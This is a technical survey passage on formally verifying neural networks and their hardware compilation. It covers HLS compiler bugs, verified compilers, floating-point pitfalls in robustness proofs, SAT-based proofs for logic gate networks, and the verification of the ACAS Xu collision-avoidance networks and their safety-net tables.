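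By the rule of thumb for tests without a failure, a perfect match on 639 images supports a mismatch rate below about 0.5 percent, and one on 100,000 events supports a rate below 0.003 percent. Both figures apply only to inputs like those in the test set. *BitLogic* (2026) reports bit-exact agreement for networks of logic elements, which is the same kind of evidence because it covers a full test set but not all inputs. Sample tests also offer little protection against sabotage. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) found that a standard compile flow's checks missed a deliberately altered accelerator.

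An equivalence proof covers every input, but engineers have to trust the programs that produced it. If EquivFusion's translator converted the PyTorch description incorrectly, the solver would produce a valid proof about the wrong function. Engineers can reduce this risk by using a second checker with a different translator. Many SAT solvers can also output their proofs for a small independent program to verify.

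### Errors in the tools, and compilers proved correct

The need for such proofs depends on how often the tools go wrong. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools*, Herklotz, Du and colleagues ran 6,700 randomly generated C programs through four HLS tools and compared the resulting hardware with the output of an ordinary C compiler. They found that 1,191 of the programs failed in at least one tool, because the tool crashed or the hardware gave a wrong result. They identified at least eight separate faults, and fixing one of them cut the failures in one tool from 918 to 17.

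One fault was in Vivado HLS, from the chip maker Xilinx. A short program shifted 294,967,295 right by one bit twice, halving it and rounding down each time. The correct answer is 73,741,823, but the generated hardware returned 6,632,959 because a single bit was missing. Xilinx confirmed the error. The program was contrived, as random tests usually are, and the faulty versions date from 2018 and 2019. But a network compiled with hls4ml may consist largely of shifts and additions, and an error like this in one neuron could be very hard to notice from the network's outputs.

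The next step, from HDL source to netlist, has also had faults. Herklotz Grave and Wickerson, in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA synthesis tools*, generated random but valid Verilog and used equivalence checking to see whether each netlist matched its source. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) describes a newer method and argues that existing ones find too few bugs, partly because their test programs are not varied enough.

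A more ambitious remedy is to prove the compiler itself correct. Herklotz, Pollard and colleagues did this in *Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis* (2021) for Vericert, which translates C into Verilog. They wrote Vericert in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and proved that any design it produces behaves like the original C program. This proof had to be done only once, whereas an equivalence check has to run again after every build and may fail to finish.

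The researchers then tested Vericert with 155,267 random programs. It rejected about three quarters of them, mostly because they used features it doesn't support. Another 39 compiled but gave wrong results, which the proof should have made impossible. All 39 errors came from the step that prints the finished design as Verilog text, which the proof didn't cover. That step printed the symbol for logical negation instead of bitwise negation. Bitwise negation flips each bit, so 0101 becomes 1010, whereas logical negation turns any number other than zero into 0. After the researchers corrected the symbol, every program that compiled gave the right answer.

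Vericert is not yet a practical way to compile networks. It lacks floating-point numbers and supports only 32-bit integers, so a six-bit weight would use far more hardware than it needs. Its circuits were 27 times slower than those from LegUp, an unverified tool, but only about twice as slow when the programs avoided division, and most quantised networks can avoid it. Herklotz and Wickerson (2024), in *Hyperblock Scheduling for Verified High-Level Synthesis*, later made Vericert's hardware 2.1 times faster by adding a verified method of scheduling operations to run together. This suggests that the hardware was slow mainly because Vericert lacked optimisations, rather than because it was proved correct.

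The ordinary Xilinx tools still turned Vericert's Verilog into a netlist without any proof of correctness. For a single chip, an equivalence proof from the model to the netlist may be more useful than a formally verified HLS compiler, because it also covers synthesis. Researchers are working on other parts of the chain. *A Formally Verified Procedure for Width Inference in FIRRTL* (2026) deals with the step in which a hardware compiler decides how many bits each signal needs. *CktFormalizer* (2026) presents proofs about circuit descriptions, but these do not automatically extend to the generated HDL source, which its developers check separately.

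Proved compilers may soon take much less work to build. The best-known one, CompCert, translates C for ordinary processors and is the compiler that Vericert extends. It took specialists years to build. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that AI coding agents working in parallel helped port it to another proof system, Lean, in six weeks. A proved version of a network compiler such as hls4ml or FINN would be a natural next project, since these compilers accept a much narrower range of inputs than a C compiler.

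### When a proof assumes exact arithmetic

Researchers also prove properties of the trained models themselves. A common one is robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input alters the network's answer. Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Hardware rounds numbers, so a property proved for the mathematical model can fail in the system in use.

Floating-point arithmetic makes this problem worse because the result can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which should equal 1. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so it can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, and calculating from left to right gives 0. Subtracting before adding gives the correct answer. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave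 well in exact arithmetic and misbehave only on particular hardware or software. Every verification tool they tested failed to detect this.

Rounding can make even a single activation function lose a basic property. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, which computes *x*/(1 + |*x*|), never decreases as *x* rises. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for a very slightly larger input. This tiny decrease is enough to invalidate a proof that relies on the property. One response is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. The researchers tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 examples, and on average the tools gave the correct verdict for 11 percent, a wrong verdict for 3 percent and none for the rest.

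Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a robustness checker that had been formally verified only for exact arithmetic. Some of its guarantees were false, all for changes to the input of about two millionths or less. For ordinarily trained networks, Murray searched test images at the usual, much larger distances and found no false guarantees.

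Murray then altered a network that recognises handwritten digits by adding a million to every output of its last hidden layer and cancelling this in the next layer. This has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so much of the fine detail is lost. The altered network was still 98.33 percent accurate, but 24 of the 9,549 images that the checker had declared robust no longer were. Rounding therefore seems a minor risk for honestly trained networks but a serious one if an attacker can choose the weights. Murray also gives a new method for calculating how far rounding can move the outputs and increasing the required safety margin to match.

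Compiled networks can avoid most of this trouble because they usually use whole or fixed-point numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition unless something overflows. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommended quantised networks as one solution, and Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic.

If engineers prove a property of the quantised model and then prove the circuit equivalent to that model, the circuit has the property too. A proof about the original model is not enough, because quantisation can change the weights. Suppose a weight of 0.7312 multiplies an input between 0 and 1. The product can never exceed 0.74. Quantisation in steps of 1/8 rounds the weight to 0.75, so an input of 1 gives a product above that limit.

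### A faithful circuit can still be wrong

Once engineers have proved that a circuit matches its model, they can test the model on ordinary computers, even with millions of images, and every result also holds for the circuit as designed. If the system later misreads an image and investigators rule out a physical fault or a mistake in a later build step, they know to look at the model and its training data.

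The proof does not catch the model's own errors, just as it did not catch the wrapped sum of −106. In the detector that Zhao and colleagues built, the circuit's outputs are almost identical to the model's, but the model is deliberately small and scores only 39.6 percent on a standard measure of detection accuracy, compared with 74.4 percent for a larger network. A proof that the circuit and model match exactly would not help the detector find more objects. To prove that a model is right, engineers need a statement of the correct answers that a program can compare with the network's. A few lines of C++ were enough for the sorting circuit, but nobody has written an equivalent for recognising a pedestrian.

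## Networks trained as Boolean circuits, and what can be proved about them

hls4ml and FINN take a network of weighted sums and turn it into logic. A logic gate network consists of logic from the start: each unit is a Boolean gate with two inputs, and training chooses which gate. Petersen and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and extended it to larger image tasks in 2024. At the end of training the network is already a circuit, which leaves a compiler little to do and removes much of the implementation opacity.

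Some researchers expect the method to also reduce the opacity that comes from training. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes the trained model as a logic network "whose decisions can be interpreted directly". Solvers can prove useful facts about some of these networks, but people can read only very small ones.

### How training chooses a gate

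The truth table of a two-input gate has four rows, and the output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1) and trivial ones, such as a gate that always outputs 0. In the original method, the wiring between gates is set at random before training and never changes.

Training normally adjusts numbers in small steps, but a choice between gates has no small steps. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains how Petersen and colleagues got round this. They replaced each gate with a formula that accepts any value from 0 to 1 and agrees with the truth table when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. AND becomes *ab*, and XOR becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. They also made each unit compute a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, which *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) writes as

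*o* = *p*₁*f*₁(*a*, *b*) + *p*₂*f*₂(*a*, *b*) + … + *p*₁₆*f*₁₆(*a*, *b*),

where *f*₁ to *f*₁₆ are the gates and *p*₁ to *p*₁₆ are positive weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts these weights.

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.7 on AND, 0.3 on XOR and almost zero on the other 14 gates, and its inputs are 0.9 and 0.8. AND gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and XOR gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.26. The unit's output is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.582. If a higher output would reduce the loss, training moves some weight from XOR to AND, because AND gives the higher value for these inputs.

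After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight, a step known as hardening. The example unit becomes an ordinary AND gate. Its inputs are now 1 and 1, so it outputs 1.

Hardening can change a unit's output. A unit with weights of 0.4 on AND, 0.3 on XOR and 0.3 on OR gives 0.6 for the inputs 1 and 0, which rounds to 1. Hardening keeps only AND, which has the largest weight, so the unit then outputs 0. Engineers therefore need to measure accuracy on the hardened network, just as they need to test a quantised network with its rounded weights.

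Real measurements must be converted to bits before they reach the first gates. Most logic gate networks use thermometer encoding, which compares a number with a series of thresholds. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 degrees, a temperature of 24 becomes 1, 1, 0. The last layer's gates are divided into one group for each class, and the network outputs the class whose group has the most gates on.

### Weightless networks

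Logic gate networks belong to a wider family called weightless networks, in which every unit is a small truth table. Kresse and Lampert explain in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) that tables with two inputs give a logic gate network. A table with six inputs has 64 entries and fits into a single LUT on many FPGAs. Six inputs allow 2⁶⁴ functions, too many to include in a weighted mixture, so training adjusts the 64 entries directly. Kresse and Lampert's method also learns the wiring.

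Kresse and Lampert trained weightless networks to control five simulated robots, usually with two layers of 1,024 lookup tables. On four of the robots, these networks performed about as well as conventional ones. On the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the weightless network scored about 7,500 points and the conventional one 11,500. A network 16 times as wide closed most of this gap. Circuits of the usual size take two or three clock cycles per decision, or 20 to 30 nanoseconds, on a small FPGA.

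Published sizes for weightless networks often leave out the encoder. Mecik and Kumm (2025), in *Implementation and Analysis of Thermometer Encoding in DWN FPGA Accelerators*, built complete circuits for the same jet-sorting task as Wu's classifier. Their smallest network, with ten tables, takes 20 LUTs without the encoder and 64 with it. The encoder just compares inputs with fixed thresholds, so engineers can check it easily, but they still have to check it because a proof about the gates assumes that the encoder supplies the right bits.

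### From the trained gates to HDL source

*BitLogic*, from February 2026, presents a framework that trains several kinds of these networks and generates their HDL source. Each part of the trained model becomes its own module, with the learned tables written into the source. The best networks recognised 99.15 percent of handwritten digits in MNIST and 93.81 percent of clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy was lower on small colour photographs, at 72.36 percent for ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and 23.43 percent for a hundred (CIFAR-100).

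*BitLogic* also reports a delay of 18.63 nanoseconds for the clothing task, but for a smaller network than the one that produced the accuracy figure. The accurate network has 128,000 units in each layer, which exceeded a limit in the synthesis tool, so the developers timed a version with 4,000 units per layer. Both figures are valid, but the study does not show that any single circuit achieves both.

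A later revision reports that the developers simulated the generated HDL source on the full MNIST test set and compared each answer with that of the Python model. The network had two layers of 4,000 units. Every answer matched for all three versions of the circuit, which favour speed, throughput and small size respectively. The comparison covered only the winning class, so it would have missed errors in the vote counts that did not change the winner. The developers did not program a physical chip.

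Synthesis still loses some of the trained structure. In the version built for low delay, the 8,000 trained tables became 7,461 LUTs when the developers synthesised the layers separately. The encoder, layers and vote counter took 14,199 LUTs as separate parts but 11,977 as one design, because the tool shared logic between them. An auditor therefore can't expect to find every trained unit in the netlist. Equivalence checking should still be easier than for a network of weighted sums, because the trained model and the netlist are both made of small tables and contain few of the multipliers and adders that slow solvers down.

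### Turning a gate into clauses

Equivalence checking shows only that a circuit matches its model. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a SAT solver to prove properties of the model's own behavior.

SAT solvers usually work on a list of clauses. Each clause offers several conditions, at least one of which must hold, and the solver looks for values that satisfy every clause at once. An AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and output *c* becomes three clauses:

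- (NOT *c*) OR *a*
- (NOT *c*) OR *b*
- *c* OR (NOT *a*) OR (NOT *b*)

The first two clauses mean that if the output is on, both inputs are on. The third means that if both inputs are on, so is the output. Together they allow only the four rows of AND's truth table.

A two-input gate needs at most four clauses, one to rule out the wrong output in each row of its truth table. The largest networks in the study have 900 gates, so their gates need at most 3,600 clauses. By contrast, the formula for a single neuron in AXOL1TL's first layer would have to describe the addition of 57 weighted numbers, bit by bit.

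The solver also has to compare vote counts. For this, Kresse and colleagues add a circuit that sorts each class's output bits, with the ones first. For example, 0, 1, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1, 0, 0. The second bit is now 1 because at least two gates are on, and the third is 0 because fewer than three are. The solver can then compare two classes position by position, without arithmetic.

### Robustness and fairness for every pair of inputs

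Most robustness proofs cover only small changes to a single input, such as one photograph. Kresse and colleagues wanted to prove a global property, which covers every possible input. They put two copies of the network into the same formula, gave them similar inputs, and used the solver to search for a case in which the outputs differ.

Without a further condition, the solver would nearly always find one. If a network ever approves some loans and refuses others, there are usually two almost identical applicants on either side of the boundary. The property therefore applies only when the network is confident about the first input. Kresse and colleagues define confidence as

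confidence = (gates on for the winning class) ÷ (gates on for all classes).

If 90 gates vote to approve an applicant's loan and 60 vote to refuse it, the confidence is 90/150 = 0.6. The property requires the network to give the same answer for similar inputs *x* and *x*′ whenever its confidence for *x* is above a chosen threshold *κ*. With *κ* = 0.7, the property would not apply to this applicant.

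For robustness, two inputs are similar if their categories, such as occupation, are the same and each numerical value differs by at most a few steps of the thermometer code. For fairness, two inputs are similar if they differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. A counterexample to fairness is a pair of people who differ only in that attribute and get different answers, at least one of them with high confidence. Kresse and colleagues also add clauses that exclude impossible codes, such as a temperature above 30 degrees but not above 20, because the solver could otherwise return inputs that can't exist.

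Under this definition of confidence, an input that turns on one gate for approval and none for refusal has a confidence of 1, while an input that turns on 100 for approval and 50 for refusal has a confidence of only 0.67. High confidence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that much of the network supports the answer. It also doesn't mean that the answer is right, and a network that refused everybody would pass both tests perfectly.

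### What the solver could and could not prove

Kresse and colleagues trained networks on five sets of records about people.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Records | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Credit risk | 1,000 | 16 | 2 |
| Adult | Income, high or low | 46,033 | 7 | 2 |
| Adult, five classes | Income bracket | 195,665 | 7 | 5 |
| Law School | Passing the bar examination | 21,982 | 9 | 2 |
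| COMPAS | Risk of reoffending | 60,798 | 8 | 3 |

Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, and the researchers trained five networks of each size. For each network, they used the Kissat solver to search for the lowest confidence threshold, to within 0.05, at which the property held. They stopped the solver if it had not finished after eight hours.

For fairness by gender and ethnicity, Kissat finished on every network for four of the five datasets. On German Credit, it finished reliably only up to 100 gates per layer. At 150 gates, it finished on one of the five networks for gender and on none of the larger networks.

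How hard a network is to verify depends on the number of features rather than the number of records, because the solver has to consider every possible applicant. German Credit has by far the fewest records but the most features. The researchers had already divided its numbers into five ranges instead of up to 20 to keep the problem small. A safety-critical system with a few dozen sensors might therefore be harder to verify than any network in the study, even if it had no more gates.

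On the Adult data, enlarging the output layer added a lot to the solving time, while enlarging the earlier layers from 150 gates to 300 added little. Accuracy was 82.6 percent with the small output layer and 83.4 percent with the large one. Many certifiers would probably welcome a network that is much easier to prove things about, even if it is less than one percentage point less accurate.

Some of the proofs covered no valid inputs. When Kresse and colleagues allowed each number in the Adult data to move by four or five steps, the solver still found a confidence threshold at which the networks were robust, but no valid input could reach it. The researchers checked for such cases and marked them. Anyone relying on a proof with a condition like this should ask for the same check.

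Conventional networks have been harder to verify. According to Kresse and colleagues, Biswas and Rajan had earlier reported counterexamples and time-outs, but no proofs of fairness, for networks of similar accuracy. The comparison isn't quite even, because Biswas and Rajan tested a stricter property, with no confidence threshold. Still, it's good evidence that the choice of network can determine whether a proof is practical.

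The proofs also depend on the solver being correct. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a solver for binarised networks, in which each neuron's inputs and output are single bits, and a method for certifying the solver's results. While building this method, the developers found a bug in their solver. They also report that tools in the annual neural network verification competitions have repeatedly reached wrong conclusions.

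### How far the proofs are from useful image networks

A network of 900 gates is tiny compared with most that classify images. *BitLogic* lists one of Petersen's smaller networks for classifying digits at 48,000 gates. The most accurate network it lists for CIFAR-10 has 61 million gates and still misclassifies about one photograph in seven.

The gap is narrower for simple images. A network with learned wiring recognises 97.96 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST with about 4,000 gates, four or five times as many as in the largest network that Kresse and colleagues verified. But each image has 784 pixels, and the German Credit results suggest that this many inputs could be a bigger obstacle to verification than the extra gates.

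Faster solvers will help but may not be enough. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that one form of robustness checking for binarised networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every case quickly, although many cases may be easy. The time-outs on German Credit are to be expected from such a problem.

### Proving that a controller avoids collisions

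In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (November 2026), Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues verify weightless networks together with the machines they control, so their proofs come closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. One example is cruise control, which must keep a car from hitting the vehicle ahead.

The thermometer encoding makes this possible because it divides each measurement into a limited number of ranges. The controller's inputs therefore fall into a finite set of cells, and the controller always takes the same action within a cell. The verifier starts with a set of possible situations, looks up the action for each cell, and uses the equations of motion to calculate every situation that could follow. It then repeats the process with those situations. If the set of situations stops growing and contains no collision, the controller is safe for as long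 as it runs.

If the verifier finds a possible collision, the mistake may have occurred several steps earlier. Suppose a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres a second and can reduce that speed by 5 metres a second every second. It needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to avoid a collision, so at 9 metres no action can prevent one. The researchers' method, ReachECO, therefore works backwards to a cell where a different action would have kept the car safe, and changes the action there.

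The change is a small extra circuit that identifies the cell from the thermometer bits, reads a correction from a table and adds it to the controller's output. The controller behaves exactly as before everywhere else. All five cruise controllers passed after repair. Given only the definition of a collision, and with full braking as the only repair it could try, ReachECO took about 19 seconds and added about 211 LUTs.

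This partly solves the problem that retraining can change all of a network's behaviour at once. When both methods were given the situations that were already hopeless, ReachECO changed about 8 percent of the cells, while retraining the same controllers until they passed changed about 97 percent. An engineer can also read each repair as a rule, for instance that the car should brake harder by a stated amount when the gap and the closing speed lie in certain ranges. The rest of the controller stays as unreadable as before, and the list of repairs can be long, with 3,309 for one spacecraft-docking controller.

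Verification also finds problems that tests miss, although it sometimes raises false alarms. A third controller, for a simulated car, had no accidents in 1,000 trial runs, but the verifier found a possible accident after three steps. This may have been a rare but real danger or a false alarm, since the verifier overestimates the range of situations that can follow each action. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the controller passed.

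The guarantee depends on the equations that describe the machine. In the cruise control example, they assume that the vehicle ahead drives at constant speed, so the proof does not cover emergency braking by that vehicle. All three examples involve only a few measurements, and the researchers regard larger systems as the main remaining challenge. Within those limits, people can know that the controller brakes early enough without knowing why it brakes at a certain moment, because the proof shows that it meets a requirement they wrote and understand.

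### Can people read these networks?

The gates in a logic gate network are simple, and the input bits have clear meanings, such as "age over 40". In a three-layer network, each output gate depends on at most 2³ = 8 input bits, through at most seven gates. A patient reviewer could write out every output gate as a short formula, which is much easier than interpreting a neuron in AXOL1TL.

The difficulty comes from the number of formulas. In the largest network for the Adult data, 150 formulas vote for a high income and 150 for a low one. Because the wiring is random, a formula may combine age, occupation and working hours in a way no economist would choose. If 90 formulas vote for a high income and 60 against, the reviewer can list all 150 and still not find a reason for the decision that a person could check, because no single formula decided it. The individual formulas don't correspond to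 requirements either.

Larger units and more layers both make this worse. In a network with two layers of six-input tables, an output can depend on 36 bits, and its complete truth table would have 2³⁶ rows, or about 69 billion. *BitLogic*'s best results on CIFAR-10 came with only two layers, and *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* notes that deep logic networks are hard to train. Better training methods could therefore make these networks both more accurate and less readable.

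Some networks are small enough to read in full. Mecik and Kumm's smallest jet classifier has one layer of ten 64-row tables, two for each type of jet. A physicist could go through all 640 rows in a day. The network is 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 76.3 percent for a version with 2,400 tables. Designers can choose the smaller network if the lower accuracy is acceptable for their use.

Reading part of a circuit can also be useful. In Kresse and Lampert's controllers for a simulated humanoid robot, only about 275 of the 376 inputs connect to anything. An auditor can be certain from the wiring that the other hundred or so have no effect. Some connected inputs may also have no effect, because a table can ignore an input. In *BitLogic*, reading the digit network revealed that all four thresholds for each pixel were zero, so the four bits were identical and showed only whether the pixel was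 completely black.

Another approach is to query the circuit instead of reading it. In *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks*, Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues (2020) translated networks trained on medical records into logic gates. They proposed using a SAT solver to generate example patients for whom the circuit gives a certain answer, so that doctors could judge whether that answer makes sense. Engineers can also find which single input bits would reverse a decision if flipped. After an accident, this would help narrow down what the circuit reacted to, but it explains only one case at a time.

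Brudermueller and colleagues illustrate how readable logic can be with a rule for patients with suspected internal bleeding. It signals danger if blood urea nitrogen is above 18.2, or systolic blood pressure is below 100, or haemoglobin is below 10 and the patient is not male. Any doctor could review this rule, but it came from medical knowledge and not from a trained network, so it shows what people hope to extract from such networks more than what they usually get.

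*Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) comes closer to that goal. Its networks consist of small truth tables, from which a program extracts an exact set of rules. The program first shortens the rules using input combinations whose output doesn't matter, and the shortened rules still give the same answers as the network. It then uses correlations between the tables to reduce the number of rules, which can lower accuracy.

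After that last step, the short rules may no longer describe the network exactly. A reviewer could then approve rules that differ slightly from the circuit on the chip, and a proof about one would not automatically apply to the other. Engineers can avoid this by building the circuit from the shortened rules and discarding the original network. They would have to test the rules' accuracy again, but the circuit would be built from the text that people reviewed, as it was at Wolf Creek.

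## Collision avoidance: networks checked against a complete table

Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the few applications in which reviewers can compare a trained network with a full statement of what it should do. An advisory table already lists the best manoeuvre for every combination of rounded measurements. Engineers train networks to imitate it only because the table takes up too much memory. They can then compare each network with the table entry by entry and find every disagreement without understanding the network's weights.

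### The advisory table

Large commercial aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. The FAA is developing a family of successors called ACAS X, including ACAS Xu, which is for uncrewed aircraft and can order turns. *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, April 2026) reported on test flights with ACAS X for the FAA, which was still finalising its certification standards for such systems.

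To build the table, designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next situation after each possible action. A program then scores every action in every situation, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. It does this before the system goes into service, so the aircraft only has to look up the scores and choose the action with the best one.

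The horizontal part of ACAS Xu uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then gives one of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" (no action needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

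*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of ACAS-Xu with five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers 89,799,840 situations, from every combination of 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 time values, and takes up 944 megabytes. The five tables need about 4.7 gigabytes, but the latest versions of one common flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

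*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) proposed replacing an early version of the table with 45 small neural networks, which performed as well as the table in simulations. There is one network for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 weights and biases. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks fit into about 2.4 megabytes. The networks are small, publicly available and meant for a real safety task, and researchers adopted them as a standard test for tools that verify neural networks.

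### What Reluplex proved

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these networks to test Reluplex, a solver they had designed for ReLU networks. For any one pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear formula, which the simplex method can handle quickly. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex avoids trying most of these patterns by postponing the decision about which neurons are active. It treats a neuron's sum and its output as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only when it has repaired the same neuron five times.

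One example in the study is a network with one input, *x*, and two hidden neurons, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), whose outputs are added together. The solver has to find an input between 0 and 1 for which the result is at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises the result to 0.5 to meet the requirement. It then raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 to make the addition correct. That neuron's sum is still 0, which would give an output of 0, so the solver raises the sum to 0.5, and then *x* as well. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0. All the constraints are now satisfied, and the solver has found an answer, *x* = 0.5, without splitting any cases.

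Like a SAT solver, Reluplex proves a property by ruling out every input that would violate it. Katz and colleagues tried it on ten properties, including these five.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
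| The network never advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| The network advises "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| The network never advises a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advisory, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False, with a counterexample | 11 hours |

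These networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier tools had verified. But Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so verification time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Later tools are much faster, but their speed still varies by property. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports that one of them could check each of the first four properties within ten minutes but needed 1.7 hours for the one about strong turns that Reluplex had left unfinished. Researchers have also extended the approach to other kinds of network, such as the convolutional networks common in image processing (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026).

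However fast the solver is, checking ten properties leaves most of the advice untested. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the early networks with the advisory tables. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99 percent of situations where its advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where its advice was to turn. Part of this gap may come from differences between versions, because the networks were trained on an early prototype with nine time values and the tables have ten. Even so, high average accuracy can hide poor performance in the rare situations that matter most.

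Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables themselves, and four failed for at least one table. The first property in the list above failed for three of the five. Either these properties are too strict or the tables contain bad advice, and a solver can't determine which.

### Testing every input

These networks have few inputs, which makes a simpler method possible. Jia and Rinard round each measurement to the nearest value in the table before it reaches the network. The network then receives only a limited number of input combinations, so engineers can run it on all of them.

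This version of the problem had 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, or 860,672 inputs for a given time and previous advisory. A single processor core ran a small network on every input in 0.38 seconds and a larger network in 0.87 seconds. ReluVal, a verification tool that analyses a network's internal calculations, took 0.62 seconds to check a single property on the small network and 171 seconds on the larger one. Full testing slows down much less than ReluVal with bigger networks because its running time depends mainly on the number of inputs, and one run can check any number of properties.

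Full testing also avoids the problem of proofs that assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard point out that engineers can run the test on the actual program or device that will be used, so the results include its rounding errors. For a compiled network, that device would be the FPGA.

### How a safety net works

Engineers run the trained network on every entry in the table and save the entries it gets wrong, together with the correct advice. In operation, the system first searches these saved entries. If it finds the current situation there, it uses the saved advice, and otherwise it uses the network's output. The combined system gives the table's advice at every entry regardless of the network's accuracy, though a less accurate network requires more saved entries.

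*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., August 2026), a German Aerospace Center study, applied this method to two simplified open-source systems based on ACAS X.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 5 | 9 |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 | 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 |
| Table entries in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
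| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65 percent | 97.77 percent |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The percentages imply about 7,500 stored entries for the horizontal system and 814,000 for the vertical one. A mebibyte (MiB) is 1,048,576 bytes.

The researchers used the whole table for both training and testing, because the networks were meant to memorise it and no examples exist outside it. Normally this would be a serious error, since a network can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones. The researchers tried different activation functions, layer sizes and output formats, and trained each design five times. The best designs used ReLU and had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons. Training the networks only to pick the best advisory, instead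 of reproducing all the scores, also helped.

Christensen and colleagues argue that safety nets satisfy several of EASA's objectives by construction, including the one on how well a network performs on unseen data. The argument is convincing for the inputs in the table. Testing against the whole table also makes changes much easier to approve than for most networks, because engineers can repeat the test after retraining instead of arguing about which parts of the behaviour have changed.

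### How much memory the method saves

Christensen and colleagues compare their results with a full ACAS X table, which needs at least 4 gibibytes. The horizontal system is almost 1,000 times smaller than that, and the vertical one about 18 times smaller. But these two simplified systems cover far fewer situations than full ACAS X. The horizontal one, for instance, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet a second. The researchers acknowledge the narrower coverage and say a safety net for the full system would be considerably larger.

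A fairer comparison is with the simplified tables themselves. The entries lie on a regular grid, so a program can calculate where any entry is in memory and needs to store only the advice, which fits into one byte. The complete horizontal table would then take up 2.05 MiB and the vertical one 34.8 MiB. Both are smaller than the safety nets that replace them, and neither needs a network.

Most of the excess in the vertical system comes from the store's layout, which uses about 280 bytes per entry. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole vertical system to about 20 MiB. If each entry took four bytes, enough for its grid position and the advice, the total would be about 4.5 MiB, clearly smaller than the plain table. In the horizontal system, the networks alone are larger than the plain table, so they would have to shrink too.

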